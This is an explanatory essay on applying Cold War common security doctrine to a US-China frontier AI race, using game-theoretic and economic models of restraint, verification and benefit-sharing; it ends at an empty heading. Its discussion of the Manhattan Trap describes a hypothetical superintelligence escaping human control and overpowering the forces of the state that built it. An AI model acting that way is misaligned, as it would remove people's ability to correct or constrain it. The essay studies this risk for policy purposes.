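# Common security for AI: the strain from private developers and large economic benefits

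## Common security and what it assumed

Common security is the doctrine that no state can be safe at its rival's expense, so even enemies have to seek security together. A commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme set it out in 1982, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons and neither could prevent it. In the 2020s, some researchers have similarly argued that a race between the United States and China to build extremely capable artificial intelligence (AI) would endanger both countries, whichever won, and that each would do better to hold back as long as the other did the same.

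Governments owned nuclear weapons and would have saved money by building fewer of them, whereas companies build the most advanced AI, largely with their own and their investors' money, and both they and their governments expect it to make them richer and stronger. These differences strain the comparison, but how much they weaken the case for common security depends on what Palme and his colleagues assumed in 1982, and they did not state all of their assumptions.

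### The Palme Commission

The Palme Commission, formally the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, began work in the second half of 1980. Palme, a former prime minister who returned to office in 1982, chaired it. The other sixteen members included Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who ran the Soviet institute for the study of the United States. Egon Bahr came from West Germany, David Owen from Britain, Gro Harlem Brundtland from Norway and Olusegun Obasanjo from Nigeria. Others came from countries including Poland, Mexico, India, Japan and Indonesia. Five members had led a state or a government. All of them served in a personal capacity, so their agreements did not bind their governments.

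The Palme Commission met during a bad period of the Cold War, when arms talks had stopped and both alliances were deploying or planning new weapons. Its report, which the United Nations circulated in French as *Sécurité collective* (1983), estimated that the world had more than 40,000 nuclear weapons, perhaps 50,000, and that the United States and the Soviet Union held about 95 per cent of them. The members took evidence from doctors and military experts, heard survivors in Hiroshima, and concluded that nobody could win a nuclear war. They also rejected the idea, then current among some strategists, that the two sides could fight a limited one. They wrote that this idea assumed leaders would stay rational under intense pressure, command systems would keep working and troops would stay disciplined amid unprecedented devastation.

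Palme presented the findings to a special session of the UN General Assembly on 23 June 1982. The speech, *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982), gives the reasoning in its most compact form. It starts from the technical fact that no country can defend itself effectively against a nuclear attack, even by acquiring more nuclear weapons. Each side is therefore vulnerable whatever it builds, a condition known as mutual vulnerability, and cannot make itself secure by its own measures alone. Opponents "can survive only together," as Palme put it, because each side's survival depends on what the other decides to do.

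If superiority cannot make states safe, the argument goes, they should show restraint by giving up attempts to gain an advantage through arms. They then need another standard for how much weaponry is enough, and Palme proposed parity, or rough equality. Parity requires negotiation, since only the parties themselves can say what they would accept as equal. The negotiations have to be steady, so Palme rejected "linkage", the practice of making arms talks conditional on the rival's good behaviour elsewhere.

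Palme told the delegates that the proposals did not require governments to give up basic convictions, and the commission expected no real ideological rapprochement between East and West. Its programme listed fairly concrete steps for the next two to five years: a ban on nuclear tests, a ban on chemical weapons, equal ceilings on conventional forces in central Europe, and a zone there free of battlefield nuclear weapons.

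It is hard to say how much the report changed. *Common Security* (2022), a discussion paper from the International Peace Bureau, which campaigns for the idea, cites Arbatov's memoir. In it, Arbatov says that the Commission transformed his view of the world and that he passed this view on to Mikhail Gorbachev. This is a participant's account of his own influence, but it does show how the doctrine was meant to work, by carrying ideas from a debate among politicians to the people who commanded the missiles.

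### Neighbouring ideas and the early debate

Deterrence, a concept related to common security, means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Palme wanted a commitment to joint survival to replace deterrence as the foundation of peace. However, the Commission's long-term programme would still have left each side with a small, secure retaliatory force on the way to disarmament.

*Promoting Security*, a chapter from the 1995 report of the Commission on Global Governance, defines collective security as an arrangement in which the members of a group renounce force against one another and promise to defend any member that an outsider attacks. Common security involves no promise of mutual defence, and its parties are usually on opposite sides. The French text of the Palme report confuses the two by translating "common security" as *sécurité collective* throughout. Arms control means negotiated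 limits on weapons, and is one of the tools for reaching common security.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a conference on common security in September 1983 and published the papers as *Policies for Common Security* (1985). Contributors included Bahr, the American strategist Thomas Schelling and the Soviet official Vadim Zagladin. In SIPRI's summary, the basic idea is that a country cannot become secure through decisions about its own forces alone, because its security also depends on how potential adversaries react. Five of the essays, including one titled "The death of deterrence", address the doctrine's relation to deterrence, which was less settled.

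Two years later, *Common security, non-provocative defence, and the future of Western Europe* (1987) argued that writers were using the term for quite different purposes and that it risked becoming "an empty phrase." The article tried to make the term more definite by tying it to a specific military policy, which combined a nuclear force just large enough to retaliate with conventional forces that could repel an invasion but not mount one.

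Part of the trouble was that people read the doctrine in two ways. The idealistic reading asks states to give up some national interest, perhaps even some sovereignty, for the common good. On the more pragmatic reading, a self-interested state would choose common security if it foresaw that frightening its rival would give it reason to be afraid too. Only the second reading has much chance of persuading governments that distrust each other as Washington and Beijing do, and the AI proposals adopt it.

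### Four assumptions

Even on the hard-headed reading, the reasoning of 1982 works only in certain circumstances. Four of them matter for AI.

Common security assumed that neither side could escape its vulnerability. The Commission claimed that no effective defence against nuclear missiles existed and that nobody was likely to develop one in the foreseeable future. If either superpower could have built enough to make itself safe, restraint would have been a favour to the enemy. This condition of shared vulnerability never held for every pair of states, since a great power can defeat a weak neighbour outright and survive. The nuclear powers still formally accept that it holds between them. The *Common Security Report 2022* (2022), which the International Peace Bureau and two partner organisations published for the fortieth anniversary, notes that the leaders of the five permanent members of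 the UN Security Council declared in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

The states making the agreement also owned the weapons. Palme did not argue for this, presumably because nobody in the hall would have doubted it. Governments could order nearly every measure the Commission proposed, such as pulling warheads back from the front, limiting troop numbers and stopping tests. Private firms manufactured many of the West's weapons, but governments decided how many to buy and where to put them. Even for the arms trade, the part of the subject closest to ordinary commerce, the Commission's programme called for talks between supplier and recipient states.

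Restraint saved money, and the Palme Commission gave this point a whole chapter. Palme said the arms race "makes us poorer" and recalled Adam Smith's description of great fleets and armies as unproductive labour. The world was spending about 650 billion dollars a year on its armed forces, more than a twentieth of all national income. A tenth of what the nuclear powers spent on arms would have more than doubled aid to the 31 least developed countries. The Commission also answered the argument that military research pays for itself through civilian inventions. It accepted that military research produces some, but said the same money would produce more if governments spent it directly on civilian research.

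Profitable arms sales abroad were an exception to the general rule that a state which armed less would have more to spend on other things. The developed countries' net arms exports to the rest of the world had risen from 6.3 billion dollars in 1970 to more than 16 billion a year by the late 1970s, at constant prices, and the Commission conceded that the exporters benefited, at least in the short run. But these sales were under 2 per cent of the developed countries' exports, too small a share to overturn the rule.

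The last assumption was that the parties could define parity and check it. The Commission knew that defining it was difficult. The Soviet Union had put most of its strategic effort into land-based missiles, while the United States had spread its own more evenly across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so the Soviet Union led in land-based missiles and the United States led in bombers. The Commission admitted that parity was as much a subjective idea as an objective one, and had to allow for geography and history. Still, both sides were arguing over things they could count. Missiles, aircraft and divisions are large and have a military purpose, so an inspector who finds one knows what it is. For verification, or checking that parties keep an agreement, Palme proposed, among other measures, that a side could demand a limited number of on-site inspections at short notice in the zone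 free of battlefield nuclear weapons.

### Frontier AI and who builds it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these systems can write software, do research-level mathematics, hold a conversation and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The same system may draft a contract and look for weaknesses in a computer network.

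Developers train such a system by running a mathematical model through enormous quantities of text, images and practice problems, and adjusting its billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. A single large training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town. The chips' capacity for calculation is called computing power, or "compute", and it is the most visible ingredient of frontier AI. The finished system is much harder to see because it is a file of numbers, which anyone who has it can copy. Running it for millions of customers, however, again takes a great deal of computing power.

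Almost all the organisations that do this are private developers, companies that build frontier AI with their own or investors' money and sell it. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. They charge for subscriptions and for use by other businesses, and their governments are among their customers.

In January 2025 President Trump announced support for Stargate, a privately funded plan for data centres and other AI infrastructure. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that Stargate's investors promised between 100 and 500 billion dollars, whereas the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with public money and under military command, cost about 30 billion in today's terms. No government owns the leading AI systems in the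 way that the Soviet and American governments owned their warheads, though governments do intervene. The United States, for instance, restricts exports of advanced chips.

### How the reasoning reached AI

The article in AI Frontiers is a short version of *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which gives the clearest statement of the case that rivals share a danger from AI. The paper discusses artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical system that would vastly exceed human performance at nearly every mental task. Advocates of an American race to build it say that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, so the United States must get there before China. Katzke and Futerman grant that the winner would gain this advantage and ask what else follows from it.

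On this account, winning the race would not make a country safe, just as adding missiles to already large arsenals did not make the superpowers safe. One danger is loss of control, in which people could no longer constrain what the system does. A system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower those of the country that built it. The premise also makes loss of control more likely, because AI would have to improve very fast to put one country decisively ahead of all others, leaving little time to develop methods for controlling it. A race adds pressure to put effort into capability and too little into control. Two further dangers, on the same account, are that a frightened rival might attack before the project was complete and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overturn democracy at home.

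A shared danger does not by itself produce restraint, and Katzke and Futerman give an example of why. Suppose the American government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it abstains, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. Building is then the smaller risk, so a government that cares only about its own survival will build. Good reason to believe that China will abstain would change its mind.

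They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if confident that the other will. In their example, each side scores ten if both hold back and one if both race. If only one side races, it gets two and the other gets nothing. (The printed table fits this description only if the column player's score comes first in each cell.) With these scores, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to race. But if the score for racing alone rose from two to eleven, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The commercial and military value of AI would push that score up.

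Palme could point to two destroyed cities as evidence, whereas Katzke and Futerman reason from a forecast about a system that nobody has built. They say that they assume the decisive military advantage rather than argue for it, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Critics dispute whether AI creates mutual vulnerability at all. Katzke and Futerman's case is also narrower than Palme's, because they accept that no country need gain a decisive advantage if the benefits of AI spread gradually through the economy. They therefore argue for restraint only in a dash for superintelligence, not in technological competition generally. Their game has two players, both states, and treats AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories as infrastructure that a state controls. That assumption simplifies the model, but a sceptic would question it.

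Chinese diplomacy has also applied the language of common security to AI. In April 2022 Xi Jinping proposed a Global Security Initiative whose first commitment is to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China repeated the phrase and, in the same passage, asked countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. It also opposed exclusive groupings and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI, a complaint plainly aimed at American chip controls.

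Palme also paired security with prosperity, and the speech to the UN ends on "common security and common prosperity". But Palme expected prosperity to come from building fewer weapons, whereas in the Chinese text it comes from developing AI and spreading it more widely. The shared wording is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits on frontier AI. If anything, it suggests that China would expect a safety agreement to cover access to AI as well.

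### The argument against

The objection to carrying common security over to AI can now be put as four numbered statements.

1. Common security can govern a dangerous activity only if the parties to the agreement control that activity and gain by holding back from it.
2. Companies, not states, control frontier AI.
3. Holding back on frontier AI means forgoing large economic and military gains.
4. Therefore common security cannot govern frontier AI.

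The argument is valid. Its first premise requires that states both control the technology and gain from restraint, so either of the next two premises is enough to defeat the doctrine. Common security fails if companies control AI, even if states would gain from restraint, and it also fails if states would lose too much from restraint, even if they could impose it. A defender of common security has to answer both points or show that the first premise requires too much.

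That premise generalises from the circumstances of 1982, but the idea may not need those circumstances to work. The Commission's report offers some evidence about what counted as gain. In explaining why arms reductions mattered, it mentioned the economic relief but said the more important effect was a political climate less likely to lead to war. If survival was the main reason and savings were secondary, "gain by holding back" could mean a gain in safety large enough to outweigh the money lost. Whether it would be large enough depends on how much money that is and how frightened governments are.

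Control is harder to treat as incidental, because a promise that a government cannot keep is of no use to its rival. But a government can control an activity without owning it. Governments also license, inspect, tax and forbid what private firms do, and they already do some of these things to the makers of advanced chips. It is an empirical question whether these powers reach far enough into an AI company to make a government's promise useful to a rival, and the word "control" in the second premise does not settle it.

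## How large gains change the incentive to hold back

The size of the gains from AI needed to defeat common security depends partly on what a state expects its rival to do. With the scores in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This condition is easy to meet because the scores make victory almost worthless. To test whether large gains rule out restraint, a game has to let the value of racing vary.

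### A game with room for gains

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two states each decide whether to hold back from building more powerful frontier AI. Each scores 10 if both hold back and 3 if both race. If only one races, it scores 7 and the other scores 0.

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 7p + 3(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.5, so the state holds back if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to hold back as to race.

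Now let whoever races also receive a gain, g, which might be income, faster growth or better weapons. The state's scores become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 7 + g | 3 + g |

The state now holds back only if p is at least (3 + g)/6. A gain of 2 raises this threshold from 0.5 to 0.83, which is a lot of confidence for governments that distrust each other. At a gain of 3, racing alone is worth as much to the state as joint restraint, so it is indifferent even if it fully trusts the other state. Between 3 and 7, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 7, both states prefer a race to joint restraint, so neither would benefit from an agreement to hold back.

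An agreement may hold in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust is no help, if the rival is likely to notice cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading and a following AI power in this way. In its worked example, each country scores 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond, 1 if both advance, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the rival discovers cheating in time, both advance and the cheat scores 1. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery therefore makes cheating no better than complying.

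By the same reasoning, the chance of discovery required in the game above is (g − 3)/4, where g is the gain. This is 25 per cent at a gain of 4, 75 per cent at 6, and 100 per cent at 7. An agreement therefore needs better verification as the gains grow, and above a gain of 7 no verification is good enough.

The game also assumes that both racers collect the gain in full. That is reasonable for economic growth or new medicines, but a military lead vanishes if the rival keeps pace. If the whole gain is positional in this way, a state gets it only when it races alone. The states can then still face a prisoner's dilemma, but they never both prefer racing each other over joint restraint. So evidence that states benefit from being ahead doesn't show that they would refuse to stop together.

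### Setting the danger against the gain

Racing also risks a shared catastrophe, such as loss of control, with an expected loss of r. When g is 5, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting an r of 4 from each racer's score lowers the net gain to 1 and the threshold to 0.67.

A shared catastrophe would also harm the state that held back, but this sum counts only the harm to the racer. The threshold is still 0.67 if each racer adds 4 to a common danger, so that each state loses 4 when one races and 8 when both do. If one racer creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing, the threshold is 0.8. In both cases, fear has turned the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust dilemma, though the states need more trust in the second.

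It is unclear how much a second project adds to the risk of disaster. Two projects give two chances of disaster, and each pushes the other to hurry. Gan assumes something like this, putting the probability of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. But if the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone, a second project may change little except how soon that happens.

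Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that a shared catastrophe does not restrain a race at all. In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to succeed takes almost everything. Failure ruins both the player who deploys and the player who waits, so this loss cancels out when a player compares the two options. Under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger.

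In the simple game, r cancels out when the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no danger, because a state loses r whether or not it joins in. Racing is then better by 3 + g, however large r is. Such a danger deters a state only to the extent that the rival might also hold back.

Tan's model begins with the race already under way and takes the opponent's acceleration as given. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, starts earlier, when both sides can still choose. As Tan summarises the result, restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also concludes that adding existential risks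 to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different beliefs about the rival. Companies in the United States and China are already competing hard, which favours Tan's starting point. But a race that has begun can still slow down. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the main nuclear arms treaties came only after the superpowers had spent years trying to outbuild each other. However, neither superpower had won the arms race by then, while Tan assumes that someone will win the AI race.

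Nobody has measured r. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Gan's simulations use a baseline 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leading country develops AI at full speed, and a lower case of 25 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because these estimates differ so much, one government could reasonably think it is in a trust dilemma while its rival thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

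The value of winning is just as uncertain. Aarne and Petrie propose AI chips with built-in mechanisms that can prove or limit how their owners use them, and ask when an agreement relying on these chips would hold. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of either defeat or catastrophe at 0. They calculate the value of cheating by multiplying the value of winning by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheater's chance of winning. Cheating is the better choice if the result is more than 1.

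If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as a cheat's chance of winning stays below 74 per cent. That limit falls to 56 per cent if winning is worth 2, and to 11 per cent if it is worth 10. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They think a state that valued territory and other resources in proportion to their quantity would value winning at between 2 and 10, while a state mostly content with its position would value it at close to 1. They acknowledge that the analysis is quite sensitive to this number. At the upper end of their range, an agreement would need nearly perfect protection against cheating.

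### Evidence on the gains

Some recent models of an AI pause still include the Palme Commission's assumption that restraint saves money. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from joint restraint: 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from avoided development costs. If racing earned more than it cost, the 0.6 saving would become a loss. A loss of more than 0.9, which corresponds to g above 7 in the simple game, would wipe out the gain from cooperating.

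The gains for companies are easy to see. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November. Revenue overstates what a country gains, because developers spend much of it on chips and electricity, and some of it would otherwise have gone to other firms.

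The national gain is harder to find. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Axios (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, linked the upward revision of that figure to business investment in AI and to consumer spending. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), which was at the low end of the range for the past two years.

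As of late 2026, the economic part of g consists largely of investment and expectation. This does little to help the case for common security, because governments act on expectations. A government deciding whether to hold back will consider what the next systems might do for growth, and it will hear estimates from the people selling them.

Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have partnered with prominent AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. AI was used in combat on a large scale in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

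One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

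A count of targets measures speed rather than military advantage, and Minab may turn out to be a case where speed did harm. A rival's military planners will probably still notice the thousand targets, and their choice in the game depends on what they believe about the advantage.

### Growth against extinction

Economists can compare g with r by using the value people place on their own lives as a common unit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses it to ask how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. In the simpler of the paper's two models, a single planner with no rival decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year. That growth rate is generous to AI, since American consumption has grown by about 2 per cent a year over the past 150 years. Each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones simplifies the model by letting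 all the growth and risk arrive at once.

The planner should keep using AI as long as the growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about six for the average American, whose year of life is worth 250,000 dollars and who consumes 40,000 dollars a year. If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss from each year of use is 12 per cent of a year's consumption, so the planner never starts. If the risk is 1 per cent, the loss is 6 per cent and the planner goes ahead. But a year of life becomes worth more to people as they grow richer, and the planner stops once it is worth ten years' consumption.

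How soon that happens depends on how quickly the satisfaction people get from extra consumption declines. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume a faster decline, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 rather than the logarithm's 1. In that case, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says that the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent are "completely made up".

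The second model avoids having to choose a yearly risk. It asks what one-off chance of extinction would be worth taking in order to have the AI at all. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, and for a "singularity" that brings infinite consumption at once. The highest acceptable chance of extinction in each case is:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
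|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, infinite wealth hardly changes the limit, because at those coefficients satisfaction has a ceiling however much people consume. Longer life changes it a great deal, because years of life gained can be compared directly with years lost. The 5 per cent from the survey of researchers is almost exactly the limit for 10 per cent growth with a coefficient of 2, and far below the limit if AI also lengthens lives. Two governments could therefore agree on the growth and the danger but disagree about whether to build the system.

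For rich countries, the model suggests that money figures exaggerate g, because another trillion dollars improves lives there less than its size implies. Jones points out that people with low consumption would accept larger gambles, so China, with a lower income per head than the United States, might value growth from AI more. But Jones's planner cares about everyone's welfare and doesn't have to worry that somebody else will build the system. A government may care about its rank among other states, and nobody has shown that the desire for rank has a limit.

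Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will come anyway and asks how much making it less dangerous is worth. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national income every year on reducing the risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The exceptions are scenarios in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

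By the same yardstick, an agreement that removed a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be worth having even if it took 5 per cent off American output for twenty years, or about 85,000 dollars per person at today's income, before discounting. So even a small r can outweigh a very large g. But this holds only if the agreement removes the risk, and an American halt on its own may remove very little of it if the rival builds the system anyway.

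### The gain that a limit would remove

Jones's second model compares a world with advanced AI to a world without it, but states could agree to limit only the most dangerous systems. They would then forgo only the gains those systems would add to the AI still allowed, which could be far smaller than the total gain from AI.

AI is usually compared with nuclear technology. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, Dasdan (2025) argues that nuclear weapons had great military value but weak economic incentives behind them. Because AI is dual-use, Dasdan argues, its military and economic gains converge, and stopping military AI would mean stopping economic AI, which no state could accept.

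The contrast is broadly right, though Dasdan gives little data for it. Reactors supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but few would expect the value of that to rival what AI might add to an economy. But this difference in economic value is only part of the explanation. Power stations mostly run on low-enriched uranium, while bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a state could limit its warheads without losing any electricity, however valuable that electricity was.

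The ban on chemical weapons supports this reading. Nearly every state has renounced these weapons, even though the chemical industry is one of the largest in the world. The industry's value did not prevent the ban, because the ban left most of the industry alone. It also helped, as Dasdan observes, that chemical weapons are unreliable and armies had conventional substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol is harder to reconcile with the view that states never give up profitable technology. Private companies made money from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, yet nearly every country, as Gan notes, took part in phasing them out. These countries gained from holding back only by avoiding a shared harm, which is the kind of gain a defender of common security needs to show. The example is limited, however, because manufacturers could develop replacements, and a country that kept using the old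 refrigerants gained no power over its neighbours.

An agreement on AI could let companies keep selling existing systems and stop them only from training much stronger ones. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control to fail for AI in general but consider it promising for superintelligence, partly because no economy can depend on a system that nobody has built.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what customers might lose under a temporary limit. Gan models one developer moving from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which would take 18 months at full speed. The developer must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and may fall no more than a year behind the full-speed schedule. It can do both by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then following the original schedule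 after a delay. Because its computing power keeps growing, the delayed work takes a smaller share of it.

If safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario supposes, the cheapest such policy starts with seven and a half months of safety work and costs customers 4.1 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. A more cautious version, which also puts all the computing power left over from development into safety, costs 13 per cent. It leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe even if safety research is much less productive, against 75 per cent in the scenario's full-speed case. These results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements about speed and danger. Under the cautious policy, customers also get nothing for the first two years, which few companies could survive without help. A limit with no end date would cost far more than a delay.

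A sceptic can reply that profit and military advantage come from frontier models. Customers can switch when a better model appears, and the defence contractors' partnerships are for frontier models. Dasdan argues that the first company to reach a new capability may capture an entire market, and that additional investment keeps yielding an advantage as long as competitors are advancing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

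This reply is convincing when one company or state stops alone, but it is weaker against a joint halt, because competitors would stop too. Customers who want the best model would buy the best one the agreement permits, and neither army would fall behind the other. Much of the profit and military advantage at the frontier depends on being ahead of rivals, so it pushes states towards a prisoner's dilemma without giving them a reason to prefer a race to an agreement. A joint halt would still delay the growth, discoveries and medicines that stronger systems would have brought. Both sides would lose from that delay, and nobody yet knows how much.

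The two sides would also not lose equally. A state well ahead of its rival is more likely to win a race, so it has less reason to join an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer enough concessions to make joining worthwhile for the leader.

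## Sharing AI's benefits in return for restraint

Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions from the trailing state to the leader. Under most other proposals, the countries that lead in AI would make concessions to everyone else. This is called benefit-sharing: giving other countries access to AI resources, AI systems or the income from them.

People advocate sharing AI's benefits for two purposes. One is fairness, since a handful of companies in two countries may collect most of the income from AI while workers in many others lose jobs to it. The other is to gain cooperation by paying states to join an agreement or comply with one. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American policy, calls this strategic benefit-sharing and compares it with the Marshall Plan, which rebuilt Western Europe and also gave the United States stronger allies and new markets.

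If benefits were shared for the sake of fairness, most of the money would go to the poorest countries, with few conditions. Payment for restraint would go to states that could build dangerous AI, and would stop if they built it. Malawi, for example, has a strong claim to money shared for fairness but almost none to payment for restraint. Payment for restraint may even encourage a government to start a dangerous programme so that it can be paid to stop. But it is the only kind of benefit-sharing that could answer the objection that states lose too much by holding back.

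### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts proposals for sharing AI's benefits by whether they would share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money.

Development resources include computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods. Governments, philanthropists or cloud companies could pay for them, and AI developers in poorer countries would benefit first, and other citizens later. This would be expensive because the best chips are scarce, and any chip that goes to a newcomer is one a leading company can't use. A single resource may also be of little use without the others. A country with chips but few engineers would struggle to use them, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers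 trained in India were staying there in 2022. This form of sharing also carries the greatest risk of leaking dangerous capabilities, since recipients gain the means to build their own systems.

With shared access, companies keep the means of producing AI but let more ordinary users and businesses use it, perhaps with a government subsidy. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but somebody would have to cover the cost of running the systems. The main danger is misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons. How serious this is depends on the type of access, because a company that runs a system on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

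Money could come from companies that give away part of their profits, from governments that tax those profits and spend more on foreign aid, or from a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and sends the dividends abroad. It could go to governments or individuals, who could spend it on whatever they need most. Giving money does not transfer technology, although recipients could use it to buy chips. Shareholders or taxpayers would bear the cost, and the record of foreign aid suggests they would resist. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

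The best-known plan for sharing money is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). AI companies would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. The threshold might be a noticeable fraction of world output. One per cent would be more than a trillion dollars a year, roughly ten times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by promising to share them, so O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to commit before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. Investors who value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars may already see that prospect, in which case signing now would mean giving up more.

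A windfall clause could also slow a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that must risk disaster to earn windfall profits, and notes that a pledge leaves them competing for a smaller prize. But the clause binds companies, so a government that wants a lead in AI for military reasons would want it just as much after its companies had signed.

Countries can share access to advanced chips while limiting how they are used. The United States, for example, could relax its export restrictions for countries that accept such limits. *Chips for Peace*, another of O'Keefe's proposals, would form a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, that regulate AI at home and stop dangerous systems from spreading. Shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering computing power that recipients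 can use only to run existing systems, or chips with built-in mechanisms that block training runs above a certain size. Dennis and colleagues think these mechanisms still need substantial research. Cloud companies could also check what their customers are doing.

### What a payment does to the incentives

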